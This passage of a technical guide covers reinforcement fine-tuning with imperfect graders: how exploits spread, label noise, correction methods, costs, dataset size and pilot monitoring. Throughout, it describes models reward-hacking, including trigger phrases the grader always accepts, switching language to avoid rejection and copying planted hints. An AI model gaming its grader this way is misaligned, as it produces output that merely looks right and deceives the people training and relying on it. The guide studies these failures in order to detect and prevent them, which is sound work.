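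The replicator equation, which Rad and colleagues borrow from evolutionary biology, describes what happens instead. If x is the share of answers with the phrase, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x\,(a - \bar{a})$$

where a is the average score of answers with the phrase, ā is the average score of all answers, and k sets the speed of training. Here a is 1 and ā is x + 0.4(1 − x), so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.6\,k\,x\,(1 - x)$$

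Under this equation, the ratio of answers with the phrase to honest attempts doubles at regular intervals. It starts at 1 to 99.

| Doublings | Answers with the phrase | Average score | Answers that are right | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 40% | 2% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.44 | 37% | 12% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.55 | 30% | 35% | 0.65 |
| 7 | 56% | 0.74 | 17% | 68% | 0.32 |
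| 10 | 91% | 0.95 | 4% | 95% | 0.05 |

The average score more than doubles while the model becomes almost useless. J stays above zero throughout, so a positive J guarantees improvement only if errors are random. The equation is simplified. In Rad and colleagues' more detailed equation for GRPO, rare behaviours grow more slowly at first, so the phrase might stay rare for a long time before it becomes common.

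The example also assumes the honest success rate stays at 40%. In general, the phrase spreads at a speed proportional to the difference between its acceptance rate and the honest success rate. If the model quickly learned to solve every problem, the phrase would lose its advantage and stop spreading. But the same phrase works on every prompt and takes no skill, whereas solving problems may require something different each time. An exploit is therefore most dangerous on tasks that are hard for the model.

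Egashira and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, found the same pattern when they trained models on arithmetic tasks with a grader that accepted wrong answers containing a particular trigger. The model got 85.6% of problems right at the first attempt after clean training, but only 0.6% when the trigger was "python". When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it offered too little advantage over trying to solve the problem. The drop in accuracy depended on that advantage multiplied by how often the model used the trigger at the start of training.

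Egashira and colleagues found that occasional correct grading did not fully solve the problem. Using a perfect grader on every tenth step only delayed the plateau in models that would have levelled off. Preventing a collapse took a perfect grader on every second step, and the policy still produced the trigger.

Since the starting frequency matters, supervised fine-tuning before RFT can make an exploit more likely. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 1.2% of the supervised fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking. Two of the six models trained on them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without supervised fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack, and their real performance levelled off. Teams should therefore check their fine-tuning examples with the most reliable grader available, not just the one planned for training.

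A model can also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the grader rejected answers in English, and the policy started answering in Chinese. This is harmless if the language doesn't matter, but it would make the model unusable for most English-speaking customers. When the grader rejected correct answers across an entire subject, accuracy levelled off because the policy could not avoid the error.

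### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Some systematic grader errors depend on the prompt, so the policy cannot exploit them across prompts with a single trick. In Zhang's experiment, for example, the weak MBPP tests accepted many different faulty programs, and accuracy on other exercises hardly fell. Wrong answer keys can do more harm if they match mistakes the model already makes.

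A randomly chosen wrong key usually matches none of the model's answers, so it has no effect on training. But suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the key contains that wrong answer, the grader rejects all the right answers and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. For this prompt, J is −0.6, and training makes the model give that wrong answer more often.

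Zhu and Kang (2026) created answer keys from a model's wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results compares this with training on clean labels. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels came from the model's mistakes, and 9.8 points lower when all of them did. With several attempts per problem, the trained models solved fewer problems than the untrained one. About 16% of the labels meant to be wrong were right, so the full effect of wrong labels may be somewhat larger.

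In their titles, Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive" and Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough", but they studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors at random each time an exercise came up, so the errors partly cancelled out. A wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdict on every pass, and more training only reinforces it. A team with a noisy judge can therefore gain something from training longer, but a team with wrong keys has to correct them.

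### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a team knows how often its grader errs, it can adjust the training update. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each score r with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

For a grader with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.85, so an accepted answer scores 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and a rejected one scores −0.05/0.85, or about −0.06. On average, right answers score exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. When J is small, however, dividing by it magnifies every score and makes the updates erratic.

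The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, n. It replaces the advantage with n for an accepted answer and n − 1 for a rejected one. When n is 0.1, these values are +0.1 and −0.9. Right answers then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and wrong answers average −0.85. Training pushes the model away from wrong answers, which makes right ones more likely.

Neither correction works if it only changes the scores that GRPO receives, because the advantage formula cancels any shift or rescaling of a pass/fail score. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values in place of the advantages. This requires access to the training code, but a customer of a hosted service usually controls only the grader.

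To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent about a tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, the small model that re-checks rejections. They ran this version and four alternatives on four models. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

| Source of the training scores | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
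|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules only | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge only | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules with some re-checking | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rules, re-checking and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Re-checking without the correction did worse than the rules alone for three of the four models, perhaps because only a sample was re-checked, so the same right answer sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

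It is less clear that the gain comes from correcting errors. With random errors, ordinary GRPO already updates the model in the right direction on average, so a correction mainly changes the size of the update. The forward correction also leaves out the comparison within the group, so a group of eight rejected answers affects the model, whereas it would have no effect under GRPO. In a test with a true false negative rate of 20%, results hardly changed when Cai and colleagues set the algorithm's assumed rate anywhere from 10% to 30%. The method therefore tolerates an inaccurate estimate of the rate, but this also suggests that the exact correction may not be what helps.

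The corrections had a larger effect in artificial tests with more errors. In one, the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 without correction but rose to 31.9 with the forward correction. Training with uncorrected errors also damaged abilities outside maths, which an evaluation limited to the trained task would miss. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, dropped from 73.9% to 43.9%, while clean training and both corrections kept it at about 74%.

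The estimated error rate can be badly wrong. Suppose the rules accept 90 of 100 right answers and reject all 900 wrong ones. If the re-checking model accepts the ten right answers that the rules rejected, but also accepts 18 (2%) of the wrong ones, the estimated false negative rate is 28/118, or 24%, when the true rate is 10%.

Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Cai and colleagues note that some bias remains if a judge reacts to style and the policy can change its style. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong keys even with the true error rates, and that nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive. In the example with the phrase, the forward correction would not help, because the false negative rate is zero and the phrase still scores higher than most honest attempts.

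### Whether an accuracy threshold is defensible

The closest thing to evidence for a minimum accuracy above which a grader is safe to use comes from *VerifyBench* (Yan and colleagues, 2026). Gupta and Joshi report its finding that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

These figures do not support a general rule, because accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. If half the answers are right, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62, and 92% to a J of 0.84. Models in Rad and colleagues' experiment still improved with a J of 0.3, so low accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why the weaker judges did harm, and their errors may have been systematic.

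Other results do not fit the threshold either. Cai and colleagues tested a language-model verifier on 500 answers and found 249 wrong verdicts. Yet training with a language-model judge, apparently the same one, improved three of their four models. Plesner and colleagues used two judges that predicted whether a program would pass its tests. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with clean training. With a judge of 4 billion, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, so that figure alone would not have revealed the difference. Each judge was used in only one run and graded a different policy's answers, so the experiment cannot show which property of the weaker judge caused the decline.

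High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a grader is safe to train against. The grader in the example with the phrase starts out 99% accurate. The fine-tuned grader in Huang and colleagues' study also did well in its audit before the policy learned to exploit it with a single bracket.

A minimum value of J is easier to justify if a team derives it from its own budget. For random errors, the number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/J. The audit example put J between 0.79 and 0.91, so training would take at most about 27% longer than with a perfect grader. If the team's budget covers the extra steps, it has no reason to reject the grader for its random errors. J can be much lower on the hardest prompts, so the extra steps needed there may exceed the budget. Even a high J does not make up for a known exploit that the policy can learn.

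### Precision or J

Gupta and Joshi note that practitioners get conflicting advice. They attribute to Plesner and colleagues the advice to favour precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and to Rad and colleagues the advice to maximise J instead of looking at precision alone. Neither paper takes such a clear position. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish a general preference. In their test of unequal error rates, one random decision set the grade for all the right answers in a group and another set the grade for all the wrong ones. If only one of these decisions was wrong, every answer in the group got the same score and the group had no effect, so the test could not separate the effects of false positives from those of false negatives. Rad and colleagues recommend measuring J early, but they also warn that false positives are especially dangerous.

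Precision ignores false negatives, so a grader can achieve perfect precision by accepting only answers identical to the reference, even if it rejects most right answers and its J is close to zero. J treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful, although a policy can learn to exploit a false positive and gets no reward from a false negative.

The stricter rule considered earlier lowered J from 0.85 to 0.80. For a model that is right 10% of the time, it cut the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 33% to 18%, while the signal in groups of eight fell only from 82% to 80% of a perfect grader's. The stricter rule is clearly better in that case. If the model is right half the time, the signal falls from 85% to 81% and the wrong share drops only from 5% to 2%, so the case for the stricter rule is weaker unless it blocks something the policy could exploit.

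If the stricter rule's false negatives are more or less random, the model still learns from the right answers that pass. But if the rule rejects every right answer of a certain type, such as all those that cite a second policy document, the model will stop giving answers of that type. That can do more damage than a few unrelated false positives.

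## Estimating cost and choosing the size of the dataset

Random grader errors lengthen training roughly in proportion to 1/J. The cost of each extra step depends mainly on how many answers the policy generates and how long they are. The number of different prompts hardly affects this cost, because a run can reuse each prompt many times. Adding prompts mostly takes people's time to write and check the reference answers.

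### The cost formula

On a service that charges by the hour, a run costs

$$\text{cost} = M\left(\frac{t\,h}{3600} + g\right)$$

Each step ends in one policy update. M is the number of steps, t is the time per step in seconds, h is the hourly price, and g is the cost per step of the grader's tokens if the grader is a paid language model.

The time per step includes sampling answers, grading them, updating the weights and, on some steps, validating the model on prompts kept out of training. Harder prompts lead to longer answers, which slow both sampling and the update. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, a reasoning model may take ten times as long to grade an answer as a non-reasoning model.

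OpenAI has published the log of one step, the tenth of 20, from a real job in May 2025. The job ran at $100 an hour:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 226.8 | $6.30 |
| Updating the weights | 402.4 | $11.18 |
| Validation | 101.7 | $2.82 |
| Whole step | 731.5 | $20.32 |

The log doesn't list grading separately, but the three parts account for all but half a second of the step, so they must include grading. If all 20 steps took this long, the job would cost $406. That may be slightly too high, because a job doesn't have to validate at every step. Without any validation, it would cost $350.

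The grader was GPT-4o. The log's averages imply that the policy wrote 510 training answers in this step and another 20 for validation. Of the 510, 501 reached the grader. The grader read about 126,000 tokens and wrote about 72,000 for the training and validation answers together. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so grading cost about $1.04 a step, or $21 for the job, which brings the total to $427. With a J of 0.79, the lower limit from the audit example, the extra steps would add about $115.

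A cheaper grader would have saved little here. Microsoft (2026) added GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano to its service as graders and presents them partly as a way to control costs. At OpenAI's prices, GPT-4.1-mini would have graded the same job for about $3, which would have saved $17, or 4% of the whole bill. That saving doesn't justify using a less accurate grader, and any change of grader means repeating the audit.

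Answer length is the least certain number in the estimate. In the log, training answers averaged 3,330 reasoning tokens, while validation answers averaged only 1,949. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, but a team that had budgeted from the validation answers would have underestimated the length of training answers by more than 40%. OpenAI also warns that the average often changes drastically during training. If answers became twice as long and every part of the step took twice as long, the job would cost over $800.

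### A current price

The $100 rate applied to o4-mini, which OpenAI has since shut down, so it is useful for practising the calculation but not for planning a new project. For a current comparison, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists what that company's training service, Tinker, charged per million tokens in mid-November 2026. In the log, 20 steps of 510 answers with an average of 3,376 tokens make 34.4 million tokens. Tinker charges for each token once when the model writes it and again when the training step processes it:

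| Model | Sampling, per million tokens | Training, per million tokens | Cost of 34.4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.45 | $0.396 | $29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.84 | $0.737 | $54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $5.595 | $4.103 | $334 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | $25.00 | $32.00 | $1,963 |

If the prompts are short, processing them and running validation would add a few dollars for the GPT-OSS models. The same GPT-4o grader would still cost $21, more than a quarter of the total cost for GPT-OSS-120B, so the choice of grader matters more for the budget than it did at OpenAI.

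These totals are rough. Another model would produce answers of a different length, and a KL penalty can require extra passes over the answers, which Tinker bills at the training price. The customer also has to supply the training program. On rented hardware, the cost is the number of GPUs times the hours times the hourly price, and the hours include setup, crashes and idle time.

### Billing rules and spending limits

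According to its billing guide, OpenAI charges for sampling, grading, weight updates and validation, but not for checking the dataset, waiting in a queue or testing the finished model for safety. In one of the guide's examples, a job takes six hours and the customer pays for four. In another, training fails after three hours because of an internal error. The last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, dates from the second hour, so the customer pays $200 and keeps that copy.

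The rule covers OpenAI's mistakes but not the customer's. If the model learns to exploit a faulty grader, the run still completes all its steps normally and the customer pays the full price. A customer who notices this can pause or cancel the run and pays for the work done up to that point.

Microsoft's service automatically pauses an RFT job once training and grading together have cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further limit. At the costs in OpenAI's log, the pause would come after about 234 steps, so it would not stop the 20-step job even if the grader had been useless from the first step.

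A large job would reach the spending limit long before it finished. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 training prompts. One pass through that many, with eight answers per prompt, produces 400,000 answers. At the rate recorded in the log, this takes 784 steps and costs about $16,750. If Microsoft charged the same, it would pause the job when the model had seen only 30% of the prompts.

Because the automatic limit is triggered only by spending, a team needs to set its own, lower limit for the pilot. Before resuming a paused job, the team should also decide how many more steps it will pay for.

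### What checking costs

Expert time usually costs far more than tokens. The expert costs in the table are based on invented figures of five minutes per answer and $60 an hour. The token costs are based on the prices above, with GPT-OSS-120B as the policy and GPT-4o as the grader.

| Check | Tokens | Expert time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 500 answers with no content | $1 | None | $1 |
| Sample 64 answers to each of 30 prompts, read the top two | $9 | 5 hours | $309 |
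| Label 300 answers, one expert | $2 | 25 hours | $1,502 |
| Label 300 answers, two experts | $2 | 50 hours | $3,002 |

It also makes sense to work through the rows in order, because paying experts to label answers is wasteful if the grader accepts an empty answer.

Labelling 300 answers with one expert costs about three and a half times as much as the $427 pilot, so the savings on computing alone would not cover it even if it were certain to prevent a wasted pilot. For the $16,750 run, labelling pays for itself if it has at least a 9% chance of preventing a wasted run. A team with little money could therefore label a smaller set before the pilot and save some of the expert's hours for answers that the pilot produces, as long as it finishes the audit before the large run.

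This comparison leaves out several costs and savings. Experts also need time to write labelling instructions, settle disagreements and recheck the grader after each repair, but a team can use the same audit set for several graders and runs. The comparison also treats wasted computing as the only harm from a bad grader. If Copernicus deployed a model that wrongly assured customers their data was encrypted in transit, the damage could far exceed the price of any run in this section.

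### Prompts, answers and passes

Three numbers determine how many answers a run needs: the number of different prompts D, the number of passes through them E, and the group size G.

$$\text{answers} = D \times E \times G$$

The earlier example of 500 prompts, three passes and groups of eight produces 12,000 answers, which would cost about $500 at the rates in OpenAI's log. Many other combinations have the same compute cost but require very different amounts of human work. The last column again assumes that each reference answer takes five minutes of expert time, or $5.

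| Different prompts | Passes | Group size | Cost of checking every reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 8 | $7,500 |
| 500 | 3 | 8 | $2,500 |
| 125 | 3 | 32 | $625 |
| 60 | 25 | 8 | $300 |
| 15 | 100 | 8 | $75 |

OpenAI advises starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples to test whether RFT helps, and adding more only if their quality stays high. A larger dataset also allows more prompts per step, which tends to make training more stable. Muralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, tells Microsoft's customers that 100 samples are enough to begin. Neither company backs these numbers with a published experiment, so they are best read as experience with customers' projects.

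### How often a run can reuse its prompts

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, directly tested the effect of reusing problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on maths problems and kept the total amount of training the same in every run. Some runs went through a large set of problems once, and others went through a smaller set many times. Each smaller set had the same mix of difficulty as the full one, and every run went from easy problems to hard ones.

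The error rate on held-out problems did not rise significantly with up to 25 passes. At 100 passes, the models overfitted, getting better at the training problems but worse at new ones.

The experiment can't show whether the overfitting came from too much repetition or too little variety, because the total was fixed and the runs with 100 passes had only a quarter as many different problems as those with 25. Tan and colleagues studied only maths, where a method that works on one problem often works on many others. A task like the Copernicus questionnaire depends more on separate facts, so a model trained on it may overfit after fewer passes.

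The same study shows that error falls slowly as training data grows. According to the curves fitted to the base models, which had no instruction tuning, each doubling of the data cuts the 7-billion-parameter model's error rate by 3% to 4% of its value, for instance from 70% to about 67.5%, and the 72-billion model's by 8% to 9%. A larger model can therefore partly make up for a small dataset, although each training step takes more compute. On small compute budgets, the 32-billion model performed better than the 72-billion one because it could complete more steps with the same compute.

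Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Yiping Wang and colleagues went much further, training on a single example. One problem can't contain the knowledge needed for thousands of others, so any broad improvement has to come mostly from abilities the model already had, such as working through a problem in steps or presenting the final answer in the right form. The earlier experiment with random scores suggests how much some models can improve without learning from correct grades. Training on one example may be a cheap way to find such unused ability, but it doesn't show how many prompts a task with its own facts and rules requires.

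### Answers per prompt

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of answers among prompts per step, answers per prompt and steps. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, using 8 to 2,048 answers per prompt. The experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. At a hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $360,000, so most teams will have to rely on published results.

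Small groups did best when the total number of answers was small. They allow more updates, and the models improved quickly at first. Progress then levelled off, and larger groups did better as the total grew. On problems that the untrained model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best group size rose with the total until it reached 512. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best size levelled off sooner, because large groups used many answers on problems that still gave no signal.

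Cheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger groups to interference between problems. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another, and even in the easier set some problems ended with a success rate near zero. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

Few RFT projects will be large enough for groups of 512 to make sense. With 32 prompts per step, a single step would use 16,384 answers, more than the entire 12,000-answer run. The result for small budgets, which favours groups of about 8 or 16, is the relevant one for a pilot. Tan and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and also found that small groups used compute more efficiently when the budget was low.

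The number of prompts per step mattered less than the group size. On the easier set, varying the number of prompts changed the validation reward by 1.9%, while varying the group size changed it by 9.2%. On the harder set, the changes were 2.2% and 3.1%. A team that controls its own training code should adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, when it changes the number of answers per step. The best rule that Cheng and colleagues tried was to scale the learning rate with the square root of the number of answers, so a team that quadruples the answers would double the learning rate.

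These experiments provide little evidence about faulty graders, and training with large groups depends heavily on the grader being right about rare successes. The advantage of a lone accepted answer rises from +2.65 in a group of eight to +7.9 in a group of 64. If the model cannot solve a prompt and the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, the chance of at least one false positive in the group rises from 15% to 73%. The same budget covers an eighth as many groups of 64, so the expected number of false positives stays the same. Larger groups therefore don't remove the need to read the accepted answers to the hardest prompts.

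### Risks of a small dataset

A small dataset can easily miss a kind of prompt that matters in use. If 2% of customers' questions concern data deletion, a random sample of 60 questions has a 30% chance of containing none of them (0.98⁶⁰). With 500 questions, the chance is negligible. OpenAI's sample data for Copernicus has six rows, and the correct verdict is "yes" in four and "needs review" in two. A model trained on rows like these would never earn a reward for answering "no", and a real dataset of a few dozen rows could have the same gap. Choosing prompts from each topic and each verdict is safer than drawing them at random.

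Training on one kind of task doesn't reliably improve others. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, training on maths hardly changed results on code and science questions, and it made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles. The difficulty of the problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, it lost the ability to solve many easier ones. Mixing in easier problems largely prevented this but slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

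Memorisation is the other danger. With 60 prompts, 25 passes and groups of eight, the model writes 200 answers to each prompt. It may learn the 60 answers without learning how to find them, and the training reward would rise either way. Cheng and colleagues compared a dataset of 500 problems with one of 6,000. Performance on new problems kept improving up to groups of 512 with the larger dataset, but groups of that size led to overfitting with the smaller one, for which the best size was 256. Their experiments involved far more answers per problem than the 200 in this example, but a dataset of 60 prompts is also much smaller than either of theirs.

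Once a model has memorised a prompt, its answers differ in score only because of grading errors, as happened when the unstable judge scored eight equally good answers. Stopping early or replacing memorised prompts is better than paying for more training steps on them.

Errors in the answer key also matter more in a small dataset. One wrong key among 60 affects 1.7% of the training, and with 25 passes, training repeats the error 25 times. Checking all 60 keys costs only $300 in the example above, so it is worth checking every one.

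### Risks of a large dataset

Checking all 10,000 reference answers at $5 each would cost $50,000, so nobody is likely to do it. Checking a random sample of 300 would cost $1,500. If the sample contains no errors, probably fewer than 1% of the 10,000 answers are wrong, but that could still be almost 100 answers.

Those errors may also be concentrated in one part of the dataset. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 rows come from an outdated version of the Copernicus policy and all have wrong keys. A random sample of 300 rows has about a 54% chance of including none of them. The team should therefore record where each row came from and check some rows from every source, topic and template, with extra attention to sources that are new or generated by a model.

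The grader's audit can become outdated in the same way. If a team measures error rates on 300 answers about encryption and access control and then adds 5,000 questions about data retention, it can't rely on the old rates for the new topic. The new questions may need different reference answers, or the rubric may lack a rule for them. Each new type of prompt needs its own sample of labelled answers before it enters training.

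For most projects, a reasonable first dataset has 100 to 300 training prompts that cover the main topics, verdicts and levels of difficulty, with every reference answer checked. Validation and the audit set need additional prompts. Sampling eight answers per prompt on each of three passes over 200 prompts produces 4,800 answers, which costs about $200 at the rates in OpenAI's log. If the model then improves on the training prompts but not on new ones, it is better to spend money on more varied prompts than on more passes.

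## Running a pilot and reading its results

The audit and the search for exploits both use answers from the model before reinforcement fine-tuning. A pilot run shows what happens once the policy adapts to the grader. Nobody will deploy the resulting model, so the pilot is worthwhile even if the model learns to cheat.

Splitting the pilot into three runs of increasing length makes sense because a broken grader shows up within minutes, while reward hacking may take hundreds of steps to appear. The sizes below are rules of thumb, not experimental results.

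| Run | Size | Settle beforehand | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical test | 3 to 5 steps, about 20 prompts | The scores that known answers should get | Answers go missing or get unexpected scores |
| Short run | 20 to 50 steps, 100 to 300 prompts with checked keys | Accuracy before training, and which answers experts will label | Accuracy falls, or one kind of wrong answer passes on several prompts |
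| Long run | Several hundred steps, with many hard prompts | Number of steps, spending limit, and how often someone reads answers | An exploit spreads |

All three should use the grader, instructions, reasoning effort and length limit planned for the full run, because settings that use less compute can hide an exploit. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied the logic benchmark on which models list the labels of the examples instead of stating the rule behind them. GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Of the 498 shortcuts counted across all models, 458 were in the harder half of the difficulty levels. A pilot with easy prompts or low effort could have missed the problem.

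### The first few steps

The technical test checks for broken parts, such as a grader that reads the wrong field or a length limit that cuts answers off. The prompts should include some that the untrained model nearly always gets right and some that it nearly always gets wrong, because an unexpected average score on either group points to a fault. Afterwards, the team can export the answers and grade them again outside the training service. A code grader should return exactly the same scores, and a judge's scores should vary no more than they did when it graded the same answers repeatedly before training.

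The team should log each answer, its score and the reason for every 0. It should also count how many answers the policy wrote and how many the grader scored. In OpenAI's log from the cost estimate, nine of the 510 training answers never reached the grader, yet every error count is zero. The graded answers average 0.447, and the average for the whole step is 0.422. The two averages fit exactly if each missing answer counted as −1, although the log includes no explanation. If the nine answers were too long, for example, such a penalty would train the policy to write shorter answers whether or not they were right.

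A job that runs to the end may still have had grading faults. OpenAI tries not to abort a job unless an error is very serious. Microsoft's service aborts a job only if the grader's code crashes too often.

It doesn't matter whether the reward rises during this run. Each step uses different prompts, so a change over five steps mostly reflects which prompts came up.

### A short run on checked prompts

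The short run should show whether training makes the model better at the task. To measure this, the team needs prompts outside the training data and experts to label the answers. The model answers each prompt once before training, and checkpoints from the middle and end of the run answer the same prompts. Each batch for labelling should mix answers from a checkpoint with some from the untrained model, so that the experts don't know which model wrote each answer.

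Using the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose training turns b wrong answers into right ones and c right answers into wrong ones, out of N prompts. The change in accuracy is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

In an invented example with 200 prompts, the trained model correctly answers 20 that it got wrong before training and misses 8 that it got right. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11 points. With half as many prompts and the same proportions, the interval would include zero. A pilot with 50 held-out prompts can detect a collapse in accuracy but not a modest gain.

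Experts can also label a sample of answers whose scores have risen since training began. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which a weak judge graded medical answers against a rubric. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. This share showed no such trend with a strong judge, but other judges that did not see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but that doesn't help if the rubric measures the wrong thing. Experts should therefore say which answer they would rather use, as well as whether each answer meets the rubric.

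The team should stop the pilot if the grader gives undeserved points for the same phrase, format or kind of claim on several unrelated prompts, or if accuracy falls by more than chance can explain. One accepted wrong answer is not a reason to stop, since the audit has already shown that the grader makes some mistakes.

The team needs to save checkpoints at times it has chosen in advance. OpenAI's service creates one at each validation step but keeps only the three with the highest validation reward. If the policy is exploiting the grader, those are probably the worst models. Pausing the job creates an extra checkpoint, which the team can test before resuming.

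### Training and validation reward

Training reward is the average score of the answers in a step. The prompts change between steps, so a single value is hard to interpret, and even a rising trend shows only that the grader is accepting more answers. In Zhang's experiment with weak unit tests, for instance, training reward was over 8 points higher with no gain on other exercises.

Validation reward is the average score on prompts that the policy does not train on. It is steadier than training reward because the prompts stay the same, but it may be based on very few answers. In OpenAI's log, it was 0.675, averaged over 20 answers. An average of 20 pass/fail scores is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

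Microsoft advises customers that the model may be reward hacking if the training and validation rewards diverge significantly. That can happen when an exploit works only on the training prompts. But a more common cause of a widening gap may be that the policy has memorised the training prompts and learned nothing that helps with others, which does not indicate a fault in the grader.

An exploit that works on every prompt is more dangerous, because it raises both training and validation reward and leaves no gap between them if the same grader scores both. In the earlier example of a phrase that the grader always accepts, the average score more than doubles while right answers almost disappear. Validation reward would also rise, because the phrase works just as well on prompts the policy has never seen.

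Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced this result with a real language model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the policy could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of right answers, wrong answers that the grader accepted, and answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

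The planted hint and the fine-tuning on wrong answers made hacking easy to learn, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But it does show that a model can earn high validation reward while giving almost no correct answers.

### Scores, errors, length and labels

If a grader combines several scores, the team should plot each one separately. Suppose the Copernicus verdict score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while the explanation score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 (invented figures). Their average rises from 0.60 to 0.70, even though the model now gives more wrong verdicts. Separate curves show both changes, but they can't show whether the explanations actually improved.

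Error counts have the opposite strength. They reveal crashes and unreadable answers, but a grader that confidently accepts a wrong answer records no error.

A change in answer length shows that the policy is behaving differently, but not whether it has improved. Microsoft notes that the number of reasoning tokens typically rises and falls during training. The team should track the length of the visible answer separately from that of the reasoning, because padding appears in the answer. It should also look at the spread of lengths. If answers are about 400 tokens long and 5% of them shrink to one token, the average falls by only about 5%, even though those short answers may be exploits. A list of the most common openings and of identical answers would reveal such an exploit sooner.

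Of these measurements, only trusted labels measure correctness directly. They are expensive, so samples are small, and they are only as good as the people or models that assign them. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges produced answers that also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger "gold" judge meant to check them. A team that uses a stronger model to save on experts still needs experts to check some of that model's labels at each checkpoint.

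Reading answers side by side also helps, because a trick that looks like a quirk in one answer is obvious when it recurs across ten. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, letting a model compare ten attempts by a coding agent raised its score for detecting artificial examples of hacking from 0.45 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hacks that depended on the meaning of the code remained hard to detect.

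### Why a training log can't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a team can't, in general, avoid labelling by logging more, for instance by recording every answer, probability and weight update.

The argument compares two hypothetical versions of a task with the same prompts and the same grader. The grader accepts only right answers in one version but accepts some wrong answers in the other. Training starts from the same model and uses the same random choices in both, so the policy writes the same first answers, the grader gives them the same scores, and the algorithm makes the same update. This repeats at every step until training ends, which makes the two logs identical. Any alarm computed from the logs therefore goes off in both cases or in neither.

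A team may know that some accepted answers are wrong, but the log doesn't show which ones. An automatic adjustment based only on the log therefore can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing right answers. A KL penalty has the same limit because it doesn't distinguish changes toward right answers from changes toward wrong ones.

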